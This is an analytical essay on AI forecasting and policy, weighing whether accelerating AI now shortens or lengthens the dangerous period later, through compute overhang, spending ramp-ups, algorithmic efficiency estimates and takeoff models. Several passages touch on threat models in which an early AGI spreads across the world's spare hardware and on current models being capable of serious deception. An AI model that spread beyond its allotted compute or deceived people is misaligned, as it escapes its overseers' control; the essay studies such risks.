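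The estimate of *v* is better supported. Christiano expected technical work on AI risk to grow enormously once systems became dangerous, and researchers to study failures much closer to the ones that matter. He thought the effect was even stronger for policy. He judged one day of policy work in 2023 to be worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and expected the value to double several more times. If so, *v* could be 4 or 8 for policy work, compared with 2 for technical research.

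The argument also can't justify faster progress in general. Speeding up everything by a day must bring dangerous AI exactly one day closer, so Christiano notes that the average clawback over all kinds of progress is zero. If some kinds give time back, others must take extra time away. He expects the neglected kinds to give back more time.

Christiano would also "strongly discourage" anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, partly because companies were already looking for the same improvements. He concluded only that safety researchers who study what models can do and publish their findings will speed AI up a little, and that this does less harm than they fear.

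### GPT-3 in 2010 and GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano has also applied the idea to the past. He thinks faster progress was probably good for the world until about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and probably bad after that.

Christiano guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world would have reached the capability level of early 2023 in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five, which is again a clawback of one half. Progress from GPT-3 to the models of early 2023 would have taken about eight years instead of less than three, and researchers would have had a language model worth studying throughout that time.

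He also imagines a world that trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and a very large number of inferior computers. That price looks low given the chips of 2012, but a higher one would strengthen the point. With so much already spent, nobody could have scaled up quickly. Further progress would have needed a lot of human labour and would have been easier to regulate. AI would already have been running on a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less hardware for it to spread to, so he thinks an intelligence explosion might have been several times slower.

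These histories are imagined, and an imagined history can always be made to turn out well. Very few people worked on AI safety in 2012, and it isn't obvious what they would have done with a GPT-4. Christiano considers the objection that the world used the decade from 2012 to 2022 to prepare, but he doesn't think the preparation was worth as much. He was less confident about the present, and in 2023 he judged further acceleration harmful in expectation because society had begun to invest in understanding AI and developers were already on course to scale up very fast. He added that he might turn out to be wrong, since faster progress in 2023 would have been beneficial if really useful safety work hadn't started by then.

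### Why a single curve gives nothing back

The simplest model of AI progress gives no support to the idea of clawback at all. Suppose capability grows exponentially:

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{gt}$$

A discovery then lifts capability overnight to where it would have been in a year. From that day on, it follows

$$C(t) = C_0 e^{g(t+1)}$$

and reaches every later milestone exactly one year early. The time between any two later milestones stays the same. In terms of the table, *r* is 0, and the world has lost a year.

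Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, feared worse than this, arguing in 2023 that a small push early on an exponential has large consequences later. This is true in absolute terms, because a model that is twice as capable today will be ahead by a much bigger amount in ten years. But as a critic pointed out, doubling capability today brings a dangerous system forward by only one doubling time. The push in their diagram was also not small, at a third to a half of the time remaining before catastrophe.

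The result holds not only for exponential growth but for any model in which the current level of capability alone determines how fast capability grows, even if growth accelerates sharply. Moving a year ahead along such a curve makes the same future arrive a year sooner.

Clawback therefore depends on some other input that doesn't speed up as much as AI does. Christiano suggests building chip factories, training new researchers, developing products, and persuading investors to pay for bigger training runs, all of which take time however capable the models are. If AI looks a year more advanced, these may all happen sooner, but by less than a year. AI then gets ahead of these inputs, and further progress is delayed until they catch up.

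### The ramp-up

Spending is the clearest example, and Gloor (2023) uses it in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* to find out when the argument fails. During the spending ramp-up, compute for the largest training runs grows because developers spend more and because chips get better. The ramp-up ends when developers are spending as much as they are willing to. After that, growth comes mainly from better chips and is much slower.

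Suppose the largest training run costs $1 billion today and no developer will ever spend more than $100 billion on one. Budgets grow 3.5-fold a year until they reach that ceiling. Each year, better chips let a dollar buy 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, while methods stay the same. Now suppose developers spend next year's budget today and stay a year ahead of the old schedule until they reach the ceiling.

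A system that needs 100 times today's compute arrives after 2.0 years instead of 2.8. A system that needs 1,000 times today's compute arrives after 5.8 years in either case, because by then developers have long been at the ceiling and are waiting for the same chips.

If the second system is the dangerous one, the rush takes away nine months at the beginning but adds all nine back before that system arrives, which would be an excellent trade. But if the dangerous system is the one that needs 100 times today's compute, the rush only brings it nine months closer. Gloor argues that the same applies to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Spending faster now can make the takeoff slower if transformative AI comes after the ramp-up, but mostly shortens timelines if it comes during the ramp-up.

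Someone who still wants to hurry can reply in two ways, Gloor continues. One is to be confident that transformative AI is too far off to arrive during the ramp-up, and he saw no grounds for such confidence even in 2023. The other is to accept a worse outcome if AI comes soon in exchange for a better one if it comes late. He doubts that this is a good exchange because the two mistakes are so unequal. People who slow down too late can't undo it, whereas people who slow down too early may lose little. If transformative AI is more than ten years away, a developer that evades the limits still can't build anything that threatens humanity. (An early slowdown can have costs of its own if progress rebounds afterwards.)

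The ramp-up is still under way, with training budgets growing severalfold a year. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that many people expect AI to be using most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030. Compute could not keep growing at its current rate after that.

The slowdown might then be large. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It combines the past trend with OpenAI's forecasts of its spending up to 2030. It projects that agents will reach one-month tasks in 2033, four years later than they would if compute kept growing as before. Altman's argument depends on a delay of this kind, but the projection is mainly illustrative and leaves out the possibility that AI sharply accelerates progress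 in its own software.

The case for clawback depends on when an intelligence explosion begins. If it begins within two years, which many experts consider plausible, the dangerous part of the takeoff will start while budgets are still rising, and the slower growth after 2030 will come too late to help. Anyone confident that it is ten years away has much better reason to believe in clawback.

### Can extra spending make the takeoff faster?

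In Gloor's unfavourable case, a speed-up brings no benefit. Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) argues that more spending could do harm. Riché began with the idea that early investment would soften the takeoff, but built a small model that gave the opposite result.

The model measures capability by adding three logarithms:

$$\log(\text{investment}) + \log(\text{hardware efficiency}) + \log(\text{software efficiency})$$

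Takeoff begins when the sum reaches a fixed level, at which AI can do perhaps 90% of mental work. Each term also has a limit. A developer that relies more on money to reach the starting level needs less from chips and methods. Suppose it takes ten more factors of ten to start the takeoff. If money supplies four of them rather than two, chips and methods have to supply only six rather than eight, which leaves more of their possible gains unused when the takeoff starts. Those unused gains are dangerous because AI researchers can find better software within days or weeks, while a new data centre takes months even if AI plans it.

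A second effect makes this stronger. A developer can run copies of an AI on the same computer that trained it, and a bigger computer runs more copies. In Riché's model, a budget 100 times as large allows ten times as many AI researchers at the start of takeoff, who together do about three times as much research.

Riché tripled the rate at which developers use up their room to spend before takeoff. With only the first effect, the maximum speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. With both, it rose from 24 to 52. These speeds are unrealistic, and Riché stresses that they are meant to illustrate the direction and rough strength of the effects. If timelines are long and spending would reach its ceiling before takeoff anyway, early investment doesn't change the speed. It just gives people longer to study more capable models, which agrees with Gloor.

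The direction seems plausible to me only for the first effect, which is small. -

The larger one depends on research output rising steeply with the number of copies, and Riché warns that the model may greatly overstate it. It also assumes that each copy takes little compute to run. Reasoning models have since increased the compute needed for each answer, so a training computer of a given size can run fewer copies.

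One commenter found a mistake, which Riché acknowledged, and correcting it pushes the result in the opposite direction. The model treats the room to spend as fixed, but it grows as the world makes more AI chips, doubling every couple of years. Developers who ramp up quickly give it less time to grow. Christiano's imagined GPT-4 of 2012 raises a similar doubt. Riché counts only the copies that fit on the training computer, but an AI that already occupies much of the world's hardware has little left to spread to. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the model gives only a weak reason to fear a negative *r* during the ramp-up.

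### Is closing an overhang any different from progress?

Conjecture's researchers made the more basic objection that closing an overhang requires getting new abilities out of AI, which is itself progress. Their example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason in steps before it answers. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before most people did. Once it became public, laboratories trained models to do it and capability rose. On their account, AI progressed more slowly while few people knew the technique, and publicising it early to prevent a later surprise would have lost that extra time.

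Christiano disputes the history. He reports that people found the method independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, but that it didn't spread because it didn't yet work very well. It caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it. If so, the delay between the method's discovery and its wide adoption barely slowed progress.

Closing an overhang is progress, as Conjecture says, and Christiano never denied it. He claims that some progress now replaces progress later, and whether it does depends on what would otherwise have happened. Two extreme cases from the 2023 debate show the difference. In one, closing an overhang is the only step left before AGI, so closing it sooner is plainly bad. In the other, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and somebody has a button that produces five years of progress at once, followed by five years of none, after which research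 continues as it would have anyway. If they press it, AGI still arrives in ten years, but people get five years with better systems to study.

Real speed-ups fall somewhere in between. They come closer to the button if somebody would soon have closed the overhang anyway, and if closing it early doesn't attract more money or lead to further discoveries. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did badly on the second condition. Second Thoughts describes a feedback loop at OpenAI and Anthropic in which success brings in investment, customers and talented staff, who produce more success. Christiano had heard the objection that progress builds momentum, and thought that theory and the previous ten years both counted against it. The three years since have been kinder to it. The pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has more than doubled, and there is no sign yet of the slowdown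 that was supposed to follow. (It could still come when the ramp-up ends, and nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving now if 2023 had been quieter.)

Conjecture also argued that people should hold any case for acceleration to an unusually high standard. People can gain money and prestige by speeding up AI, so they will come up with clever arguments for it whether or not those arguments are true, and a single group can act on them without anyone else's consent. One of the critics replied that safety researchers had hardly heard any such arguments, and that people should judge them by putting in numbers. The suspicion is fair in OpenAI's case, because the conclusion was so convenient for its business. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but whether it is right still depends on *r* and *v*.

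### What later time is worth

The value of later time looks clearer now than it did in 2023, mainly because we have reached some of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all of these things, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if developers spent another year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk. The extra time would also let the public decide how to use the technology.

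If this is right, *v* was high for a speed-up in 2023, because a day lost then was worth little and any day regained now would be worth a great deal. Amodei has an interest in the comparison, since it implies that Anthropic was right not to slow down while it was catching up with OpenAI. The comparison also understates how much time was worth in the earlier period. Gloor pointed out in 2023 that GPT-3 had already made new alignment experiments possible, and that policymakers had started to listen after ChatGPT. A law that takes three years to pass would be in force by now if legislators had started on it then.

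For a speed-up today the sum is different, because the time we would be giving up is the valuable kind. It would pay only if time later in the takeoff were worth much more again. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests something close to this by asking when a developer should pause for safety research. The model covers the 18 months between AI that can do all of a laboratory's programming and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. A short pause changes the total danger by an amount that depends on three things:

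$$\text{value of a month} = mA - w$$

Here *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of living with the current model for another month. As the takeoff goes on, *A* shrinks because some of the danger has already passed, and *w* grows because the current model is stronger. A month's pause therefore helps most at the start, when it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. By the sixteenth month, pausing does more harm than good.

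Christiano argues that research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan finds that even if research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time for a year-long pause is still the beginning. If instead half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful for stronger models, the best time is two months later, but the benefit of waiting is negligible. Waiting helps noticeably only when both are true. The best time is then a little after the ninth month, and a pause at that point lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate pause.

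The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides, so the reasoning matters more than the figures. Knowledge that people gain early protects them against all the danger that follows, unless it goes out of date. Before the takeoff, the danger of waiting is close to zero and all the other danger is still ahead, so the value of an extra month depends almost entirely on whether people can learn anything from weak models that will work on strong ones. Amodei thinks they could learn very little in 2023. Someone could therefore consistently believe that time became much more valuable between 2023 and 2026 and that it won't become more valuable from here.

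Gloor argues on practical grounds against saving effort for a "crunch time" near the end. People would have to recognise it when it came, and they couldn't hold progress at that point, because algorithms would keep improving even under perfect limits on compute. To have more time just before the most dangerous systems arrive, they would need to start slowing progress somewhat earlier.

The answer also depends on how much time safety work needs in total. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, even with AI helping on the research. If so, a plan that gives up two years now to gain one later is unattractive, even if the later year is unusually productive. Speeding up now looks best to people who think alignment mostly requires a short, intense effort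 with the right models.

### The premises of 2023, three years on

Altman expected short timelines to bring the dangerous period forward to a time when the industry was still easy to coordinate. He was partly right, since Second Thoughts counted only five companies in mid-2026 that had been able to spend what a leading model costs, and judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were setting the pace. But others are close enough to matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors" that can build powerful AI.

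Western developers still lead, but only by months. Second Thoughts puts Chinese developers about eight months behind, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. If the leader stopped altogether, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current gap, because Chinese companies now learn a good deal from American models. Western laboratories could therefore slow down on their own for perhaps a year before losing the lead. In 2023 it was reasonable to hope that a few friendly companies could slow down for longer.

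Those companies are now more willing to talk about slowing down, but the September Accord doesn't commit them to it, and Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without the government's support. Five companies may well find it easier to agree than twenty would, but they may still not agree in time, especially if timelines are short.

The premise about compute was the weakest from the start. Short timelines do shrink one kind of compute overhang, the existing hardware that the first AGI could spread to. But the overhang in 2023 was enormous if it means how far developers could quickly scale up. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to making AI chips. According to Second Thoughts, the world's supply of AI compute has grown about a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

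Spare compute is only now beginning to disappear. Demand is growing faster than supply, the price of renting four-year-old chips has risen sharply, and one analyst expects AI to take 69% of the world's production of computer memory in 2027. Even so, the supply of AI compute was still doubling every seven months in mid-2026. Altman's premise that there is little spare compute fits 2026 much better than the year in which he relied on it.

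*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) accused Altman of contradicting himself by warning about an overhang while planning a huge expansion of chip production. A later comment by the same writer added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. The contradiction is only partial, because chips that go straight into use don't add to an overhang. But every new factory and data centre lets the compute ramp-up continue for longer, which makes transformative AI more likely to arrive before the ramp-up ends.

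## How much of AI progress comes from spending and how much from better algorithms?

The case for clawback depends on progress slowing when budgets stop rising. If algorithms improve at a pace that doesn't depend on budgets, capability could keep climbing quickly after the ramp-up ends. But algorithmic progress will slow along with spending growth if bigger budgets pay for most of the better algorithms.

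Researchers can't observe progress in algorithms directly, so they infer it from how much less compute newer models need to reach the same performance. If a model from 2022 needed 100 units of compute to reach a certain score and a model from 2024 needs 4, methods have become 25 times as efficient in two years, or fivefold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, by attributing to it any growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Estimates made this way also include the effects of better training data and any errors in the compute figures.

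### From threefold to tenfold a year

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, using results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Prediction errors fall in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The researchers added a yearly improvement to that relationship:

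$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{nt})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{dt})^{q}}$$

*L* is the error, *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text and *t* is time in years. *n* and *d* are the rates at which better methods reduce the number of adjustable values and the amount of text needed to reach the same error. The other letters are constants. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the methods' efficiency grows at the rate *n* + *d*.

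In the best fit, the compute needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3), a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. From 2014 to 2023, this compounds to a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it accounted for six of the roughly ten orders of magnitude of combined growth.

Ho and colleagues also estimated that scale accounted for 60–95% of the reduction in errors and algorithms for 5–40%. As budgets grew, the share from algorithms fell from about a third of the improvement between a 2012 model and a 2018 model to about 7% of the improvement between the 2018 model and GPT-3.

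Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures capability with many tests instead of word prediction. Its main method gives a sixfold gain a year, and two alternatives give tenfold and twentyfold, according to a February 2026 survey of the evidence by Anson Ho for Epoch AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, published a higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models that reached that level with record-low compute. One way of averaging the lines gives a 60-fold gain a year, though the author's overall guess is 20-fold.

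Trend lines like these are often based on a handful of AI models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. The statistical models have a different weakness because they assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT argues that this assumption could bias the results in either direction, and that the true growth rate may be as little as a ninth of one published estimate.

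Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, now guesses that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, counting the training that follows pre-training, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows what such rates would mean if budgets for the largest training runs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. It measures growth in factors of ten, so a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

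| Yearly gain from methods and data | Share of progress from bigger budgets | From better chips | From methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| 3× | 46% | 15% | 40% |
| 10× | 32% | 10% | 58% |
| 50× | 23% | 7% | 70% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) Ho's best guess is that methods and data contribute more to progress than spending does, but at the bottom of his range spending contributes more. We can't determine from the measurements which is right.

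### Old algorithms that pay off at scale

There is a deeper problem with the split. Most of these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability to training compute *F* by a straight line:

$$\text{capability} = k \log F + b$$

A method that raises *b* lifts every point on the line by the same amount. A method that raises *k* makes the line steeper, so the gain is larger for a developer with more compute. In the main estimate, only *b* can change.

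Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by undoing recent improvements to a small modern language model one at a time and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the full modern recipe with an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before 2017. The modern recipe was 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

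They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the design that replaced them, at a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage grows to several hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain by 2023 at 3,360 times, or 2.1-fold a year, and divide it into three parts:

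- 352 times from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7 times from dividing compute better between larger models and more text
- 2.6 times from everything else they counted

The transformer and the better division of compute both help more at larger scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain from algorithms, measured in factors of ten. A developer that had kept its training runs at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by modern standards, would have gained only about 20-fold from algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain expected from ten years of better chips.

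Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how the effect of rising budgets can be mistaken for a steady flow of new algorithms. If researchers compare every new model with an LSTM, the transformer's advantage grows each year simply because budgets do. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each word. As budgets rise, the efficiency of these models grows about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

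The table therefore understates how much depends on spending. It credits the transformer's growing advantage to methods, but most of that advantage would never have appeared if training runs had stayed small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as training compute allows. The simplest formula with this property is

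$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T)$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* has caught up with *T*, a brilliant discovery adds nothing until somebody buys more chips. Real algorithms are surely less rigid than this, but in such a world it makes no sense to ask what percentage of progress came from each.

The evidence for scale-dependence is only suggestive. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable values, and the 352-fold figure requires what Ho calls "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023. Ho points out that capabilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, so old algorithms working better at larger scale can't explain the improvement. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

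### Better data

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that supports Ho's suspicion about data. Small models were trained on every combination of seven published recipes and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and then tested on ten fairly easy tasks. At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Making both switches cut it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate savings would give.

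These proportions may not hold for the largest models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can tolerate more low-quality text. Many improvements to training recipes also do little for efficiency but keep very large training runs from failing. They let developers spend more, so their benefit is counted as growth in compute.

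Some savings from data depend on compute that somebody used earlier. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the language model BERT's ability with 3% of the training compute, but somebody had to train BERT first. A measurement that counts only the small model's training will show a large gain in efficiency.

### How spending buys algorithms

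Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 with its own estimates of the training costs of the company's released models. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute, but only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs for those models. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the company never released.

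In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the money spent, because experiments leave chips idle more often. At all three companies, most of the spending went to finding out what works, though three is a small sample and OpenAI's figure is two years old.

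Some of this exploration has to be done at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describes many improvements that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Gundlach and colleagues note that the reverse can also happen, so a developer with few chips might discard an excellent idea. A company can also spend more on research while using less compute to train its flagship model. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025, up from $5 billion the year before.

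*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the November 2025 paper that projected the delay in one-month tasks, includes this dependence in its model. The model forecasts the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI agents complete half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency of the methods (*A*) grows at a percentage rate proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β, where *E* is experimental compute. This growth can stay steady only if *E*^λ and *A*^β rise at the same rate. In the long run, then, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments also take constant shares of the research budget, the growth rates obey

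$$g_{\text{horizon}} = \gamma \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. If γ, λ and β stay the same, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

For example, if λ equals β, γ is one half, and compute grows fourfold a year, then methods also become four times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 16-fold, and the time horizon grows fourfold. If compute instead grows at half that rate, doubling once a year rather than twice, then methods become only twice as efficient each year, effective compute grows fourfold, and the time horizon doubles. A table like the one above would show half the progress coming from methods in both cases, although compute drives all of it in the model.

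The forecast depends on γ being constant. The researchers tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same methods but differ in training compute, so if γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after a correction for models trained with an inefficient balance of model size and training text. The estimated γ was 0.454. The lines flatten a little at the top, and if that flattening is real, slower growth in compute would delay AI that can do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

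This is a reasonable check on how compute turns into ability, but it can't show that slower growth in compute would slow the discovery of methods, because methods don't change within a family. The historical record doesn't help much either, because OpenAI's compute and the time horizon both grew steadily from 2018 to 2025, and two steady trends would look the same whether or not one caused the other. The halving result therefore comes mostly from the assumptions.

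The most important assumption is that only experimental compute limits research. The researchers also tried a version in which staff matter. In that version, if OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Neither version allows for a software intelligence explosion. In the main model, adding even millions of AI researchers would not speed up progress. The researchers say their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins, if one does.

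If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress more than the model implies. Developers would find fewer new methods and also get less out of the methods they already had.

### Spending in 2026

AI developers are still increasing their spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, were on course to invest nearly $700 billion this year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute, triple its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

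Computing power grows faster than spending because chips improve. At the end of 2023 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and two years later it had about 1.7 million, a roughly fourfold increase each year. That is close to the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs since 2020, although developers have disclosed little about these runs since early 2025.

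Across the industry, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy them.

### Do bigger projects take longer?

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth in compute would soon slow. Investors won't multiply their spending a thousandfold at once, because they want to see what each step earns before paying for the next. Larger investments also take longer. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but needs about half a year to buy more than that. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and an investment of $300 billion may require new chip factories, which take four to five years.

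Edelman and Ho estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, or around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times. They expected training runs to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, since developers could shift chips from other uses to training.

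The slowdown hasn't happened yet. OpenAI's yearly spending growth has risen from 2.2-fold to threefold. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now forecasts it for January 2028.

Investors have also committed money earlier than the argument implied. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to that programme, much of which lenders agreed to before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in early 2026.

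This is stronger evidence against the prediction's timing than against the idea behind it. The longest delays come when spending is high enough to require new chip factories, which is several times what any one developer now spends in a year. Money may also get tighter. In June, Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' investment would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep investing more.

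The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that can't go on for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. For the companies to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the world would have to more than double AI investment every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion. That would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

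## Is a speed-up from spending safer than one from better algorithms?

Heavy spending on AI eventually produces new algorithms too, because experiments need chips. But a company still has to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on chips or researchers, and a government still has to decide which of the two to restrain. Companies spend money on compute in two ways that have very different effects on a takeoff. Many people first guess that spending is the safer source of progress because budgets run out and ideas don't, but that is too simple because it treats all spending on compute as the same.

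### Buying chips and building factories

A developer can get more chips for training without adding to the world's supply. It might rent machines from a cloud company, outbid another buyer for next month's deliveries, or move its own chips over from serving customers. This makes its next model bigger, but the developer can't get the same boost from those chips again.

Spending can also increase the supply of computing power, through new factories, power stations and better chip designs. This does very little for next year's model, but a factory keeps producing chips for many years.

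Suppose the largest training run uses 10% of the world's AI compute and could never use more than 40%, because other people want chips too. The world's supply doubles every year. The run's share doubles every two years until it reaches the limit, and methods stay the same. The table shows when the largest run reaches 4 times and 256 times its current compute.

| | 4 times today's compute | 256 times | Time in between |
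|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1.3 years | 6 years | 4.7 years |
| The developer takes its full 40% today | now | 6 years | 6 years |
| New factories double the world's supply from year 3 onward | 1.3 years | 5 years | 3.7 years |

If the system that needs 256 times today's compute is the dangerous one, taking the chips now gives people 16 more months with the weaker system without bringing the dangerous one any closer. The factories don't change when the weaker system arrives, but they shorten the time between it and the dangerous one by a year.

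In practice the two kinds of spending are hard to separate, because a company that bids for scarce chips raises their price, and high prices lead chipmakers to build more factories. There is also less slack than in 2023. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was still short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of its capacity, though Amazon had secured more for its own AI chips. When supply is this tight, one buyer's extra chips mostly come from another buyer, and a sustained rise in spending soon leads to new factories.

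### Clawback by source

Christiano arrives at a similar split in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. The clawback from all kinds of progress together has to average zero, so some sources must take extra time away. He guesses that the clawback is above zero for all software progress and all AI-specific investment, and "well below 0" for improvements in the quantity and quality of compute.

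He gives the same reason he gave for agents, that an early start in a neglected area mostly replaces work newcomers would soon have done anyway. Chipmaking already attracts enormous investment and is hard to speed up, so an extra factory replaces much less later work, and it is still available when better software arrives.

To see what the average implies, suppose that software and AI-specific investment supply 60% of a general speed-up, and that each day of speed-up from them gives back 0.3 days. Then the clawback *r* from compute has to satisfy

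$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times r = 0$$

which makes it −0.45. A day of progress from more or better chips would bring dangerous AI 1.45 days closer. If a day later is worth two days now, the world loses the equivalent of 1.9 present days, compared with 0.4 for a day of progress from software. (Software still comes out as a loss here, because its clawback is below one half.)

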